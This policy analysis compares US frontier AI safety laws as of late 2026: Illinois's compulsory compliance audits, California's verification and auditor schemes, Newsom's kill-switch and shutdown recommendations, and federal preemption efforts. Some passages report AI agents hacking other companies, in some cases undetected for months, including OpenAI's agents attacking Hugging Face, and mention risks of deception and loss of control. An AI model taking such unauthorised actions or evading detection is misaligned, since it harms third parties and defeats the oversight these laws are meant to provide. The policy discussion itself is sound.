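Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act, which began as Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* as a way to set safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Most of it will be familiar to companies that already comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it has California's definitions and whistleblower rules, and New York's 72-hour deadline, public register, fees and maximum fines. Registration starts on 1 January 2027, and developers must publish a framework from a year later. The Act also adds a small requirement that large developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so outsiders could compare several companies' results automatically.

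The audit is the main new requirement in the Illinois Act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in the earlier laws without success. The Illinois requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028.

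The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, doesn't require auditors to be accredited, and it lets a developer that receives a critical audit hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor's employee with close ties to the developer can take part if the report discloses the conflict.

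The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It can require auditors to read the documents on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. "Materials" clearly covers test records but less clearly covers the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run tests might have to argue for access.

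At the end of the audit, the lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for safety have the power to do their jobs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even if those offices ask for the report, the developer has to show them only a redacted version. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that skips the audit and up to $3 million for a later violation.

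The audit may not cover the whole Act. In the Senate's version, it covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, but not the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. Two legal summaries of the signed law, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describe an audit of compliance with the Act generally. On the narrower reading, an auditor who found an unreported incident would have no duty to mention it.

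### A clean audit of a dangerous model

Suppose Company A promises in its framework to spend at least 14 days testing whether each new model can break into a simulated corporate network. It also promises to use an outside security firm for the tests and to let three executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its latest model breaks in on 12 of 20 attempts. The company adds filters, but the testers find a way around them in two days. The executives vote two to one to release the model anyway, and the transparency report describes all of this accurately.

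The auditor asks for the records and finds that the tests lasted 15 days, the security firm did the work and the minutes show the vote. The lead auditor correctly certifies that Company A has substantially complied, even though the public is still using a model that can break into corporate networks.

Company B makes the same promises. Its model fails all 20 attempts and struggles to write working code, so the testers stop after nine days. Company B has broken its framework, and its auditor would probably have to report a deviation, although there is little reason to fear the model. Anyone who read the two audits as safety ratings would wrongly conclude that Company B's model was the more dangerous one.

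The auditor's recommendations wouldn't solve this problem, because the Act asks only for advice on complying with its requirements. An auditor who thought Company A's executives had been reckless would have no duty to say so. Audit results also go out of date. The Quantum Space's *AI Safety Oversight* (2026) points out that a certificate can confirm that a system passed certain tests at a certain time, but later updates and new connections to other software can change the risk. A developer could easily replace a model before its yearly audit comes out.

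The audit would still answer some questions that outsiders can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right. An Illinois auditor would have to read the disputed passage, look at the internal records and sign a conclusion. Most companies will probably use one framework everywhere, so a breach recorded in Illinois could also give the attorneys general of California and New York evidence that they could not easily get themselves.

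The Illinois audit is the closest any current state law comes to the yearly audit in the vetoed SB 1047. Both audits cover compliance and internal controls and produce a redacted public report. But SB 1047's auditors would also have had to check compliance with the bill's duty of reasonable care and its ban on unreasonable risk, which would have brought them close to judging whether the model was safe. Anthropic objected to that in 2024. The Illinois law avoids the objection because it has no such duty for auditors to check. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

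### California sets up checkers

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The first half of that description fits the law better than the second, because SB 53 gives Cal OES, the emergency office that receives reports under the law, no auditors and no right to inspect a model.

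In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had declined to support a year earlier. The request was partly in the company's interest, because OpenAI was already paying for extra monitoring and containment, and stricter rules would make its rivals pay for them too. The request also weakened the argument that leading developers couldn't cope with more oversight.

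Newsom signed two bills on outside checks the following month. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up certification for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that can review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In the example above, a registered auditor could confirm that Company A's executives had voted, while a verification organisation could tell the executives that the filters weren't good enough.

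Neither scheme is running yet. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its application criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to start operating the auditor scheme. Illinois's audits become compulsory a month after that second deadline, so developers who want to hire from California's register will have little time.

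A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join, such as legal protection. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, would have shielded developers from some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified their models. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but if a body certified a model too easily, people harmed by that model could have lost the chance to win damages.

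Under ordinary negligence law, an outside review is only evidence. A developer that had paid for a rigorous review and followed its recommendations could use it to show that it had been careful, but if the developer had ignored the recommendations, a plaintiff could use the review against it. Illinois's audits will probably work the same way, because the Act leaves existing remedies in place and a clean report doesn't block a lawsuit.

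### Newsom revives the kill switch

Newsom's September order also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess changes to the state's AI safety laws. He justified the order by pointing to people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The agency had to assess at least four ideas:

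- requiring large frontier developers to let verification organisations work inside their laboratories and carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an outside body checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

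The order did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). But Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years before. That bill had included a similar requirement. The idea did not come from the experts Newsom convened after the veto, whose proposals did not mention a kill switch, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

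The state published its recommendations on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California, the recommendations would require AI companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would need independently verified plans to contain and shut down a dangerous model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

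These proposals go well beyond Illinois on verification, and somewhat beyond SB 1047. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, whereas the proposals would have outsiders test the models. The announcement leaves open whether a company could release a model that failed testing. If it couldn't, California would have something close to a licensing system, which the final version of SB 1047 did not create. If it could, verification would mainly provide better evidence for the public and the courts.

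The recommendations also changed who would write the rules. The September order had raised the possibility of checking companies' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate, which would have given private bodies a great deal of power over the test. Under the November proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Covering all developers fits Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. It could also repeat the other problem he saw in the bill, heavy duties on harmless systems, unless the standards for those systems are much lighter.

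The shutdown power would be stronger than the one in SB 1047. Under that bill, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to make a developer stop, and a hearing could take too long in an emergency. But ordering a developer to shut down a model wouldn't stop people from running weights that have already been published or stolen. A shutdown would also cut off every customer who relies on the model, perhaps including hospitals, so officials would need good information before ordering one.

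An official with the power to order a shutdown might not know when to use it. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, days later, so such an official would have had no reason to act while the attack was going on. The power would be much more useful if developers had to detect and report a loss of control before anyone was hurt. The recommendations do call for broader incident reporting, which may prove more useful than the shutdown power.

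| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as enrolled | Vetoed in 2024 | Compulsory yearly audit of compliance, including with the ban on unreasonable risk | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control; a court can order them to stop |
| Illinois's Act | Law; audits start in 2028 | Compulsory yearly audit of compliance, largely with the developer's own framework | No duty |
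| SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Voluntary review of safety risks | No duty |
| AB 1405 | Law; scheme due by 1 December 2027 | Standards and a register for auditors who check compliance with state law | No duty |
| California's November recommendations | Proposals that need legislation | Compulsory testing and verification at every stage | Verified shutdown plans; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |

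Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to act quickly on the recommendations and said the public's trust must come from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report excellent and said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office, however, describes a power to cap it, which a future administration might never use. Newsroom America's article draws on two announcements from the governor's office and quotes no critics.

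### Who would do the checking?

The argument for outside checks starts with a conflict of interest. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its own staff decide how hard to test it and how to describe the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and may notice different risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI currently rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked. Audits also make disclosure laws easier to enforce, because an attorney general has to learn that a developer broke a promise before suing over it.

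Several objections are practical, including that very few people are qualified to do this work. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. It advises developers to start looking for an auditor now, and suggests that firms that audit cybersecurity could learn the rest by 2028. The law gives them about a year and a half after its signing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) found that AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, was still fragmented and largely ad hoc.

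Auditors find it harder to stay independent when they have few potential clients. If six companies buy this kind of audit, an auditor that loses one of them loses a sixth of its potential market. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and provide funding, which could make them less dependent on the developers. Putting verifiers inside the laboratories, as Newsom's order suggested, would give them better information, but they might grow close to the people they check.

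It is also unclear what auditors should check against. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed the standards of that name for auditing financial statements. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes assessing AI as an open technical problem. It is hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend and to predict how people will use a model, and there is little agreement about the main risks.

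This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to the audit Illinois chose. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a 14-day test for only nine days without a better science of deception. Some safety questions can also be tested more easily than others. The Quantum Space distinguishes weaknesses such as poor access controls, which testers can check fairly concretely, from deception or unintended autonomy, which are much harder to measure. California could start by requiring verification of security and containment, and leave the harder judgments until the tests improve.

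Developers may want to write the standards themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could move faster than a legislature and would know the technology well, but its members would be the companies it tested, and they could settle on standards that all of them already met.

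Audits could also make frameworks vaguer. Developers already have a legal reason to keep their promises vague, and a yearly audit gives them another. Illinois's Act doesn't ask auditors whether a framework is specific enough to check, and adding that question could reduce the problem.

### Washington's alternative

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for national AI standards. He also directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Trump argued that excessive state regulation was holding back innovation and that American dominance in AI would strengthen the economy and national security.

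An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One likely argument is that a state can't regulate business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A developer might do better by arguing that compulsory reports and audits violate its freedom of speech.

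Congress could override the states directly, but the Senate overwhelmingly rejected an attempt to do so in 2025. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would pre-empt nearly all state AI laws. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called it "essentially a wish list" for a divided Congress. Illinois enacted its law four months later despite the administration's strong opposition, as Levi and colleagues note. In September Newsom still cited Congress's inaction as his reason for going further.

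The frontier laws so far give little support to the administration's best argument, that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The argument will be stronger if California requires testing against its own standards.

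The federal government, meanwhile, has moved towards voluntary checks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

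If the companies keep to that date, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work without the rules they are supposed to apply. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. California could still enforce the promise if the company wrote it into its published framework, because breaking a framework is illegal there.

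Illinois law allows another way to connect the two systems. The state's emergency agency can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules if it includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The accord probably doesn't qualify, but federal guidance based on it might. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would have to declare this to the state, and any failure to meet the standard would then violate Illinois law, even if the standard was voluntary under federal law.
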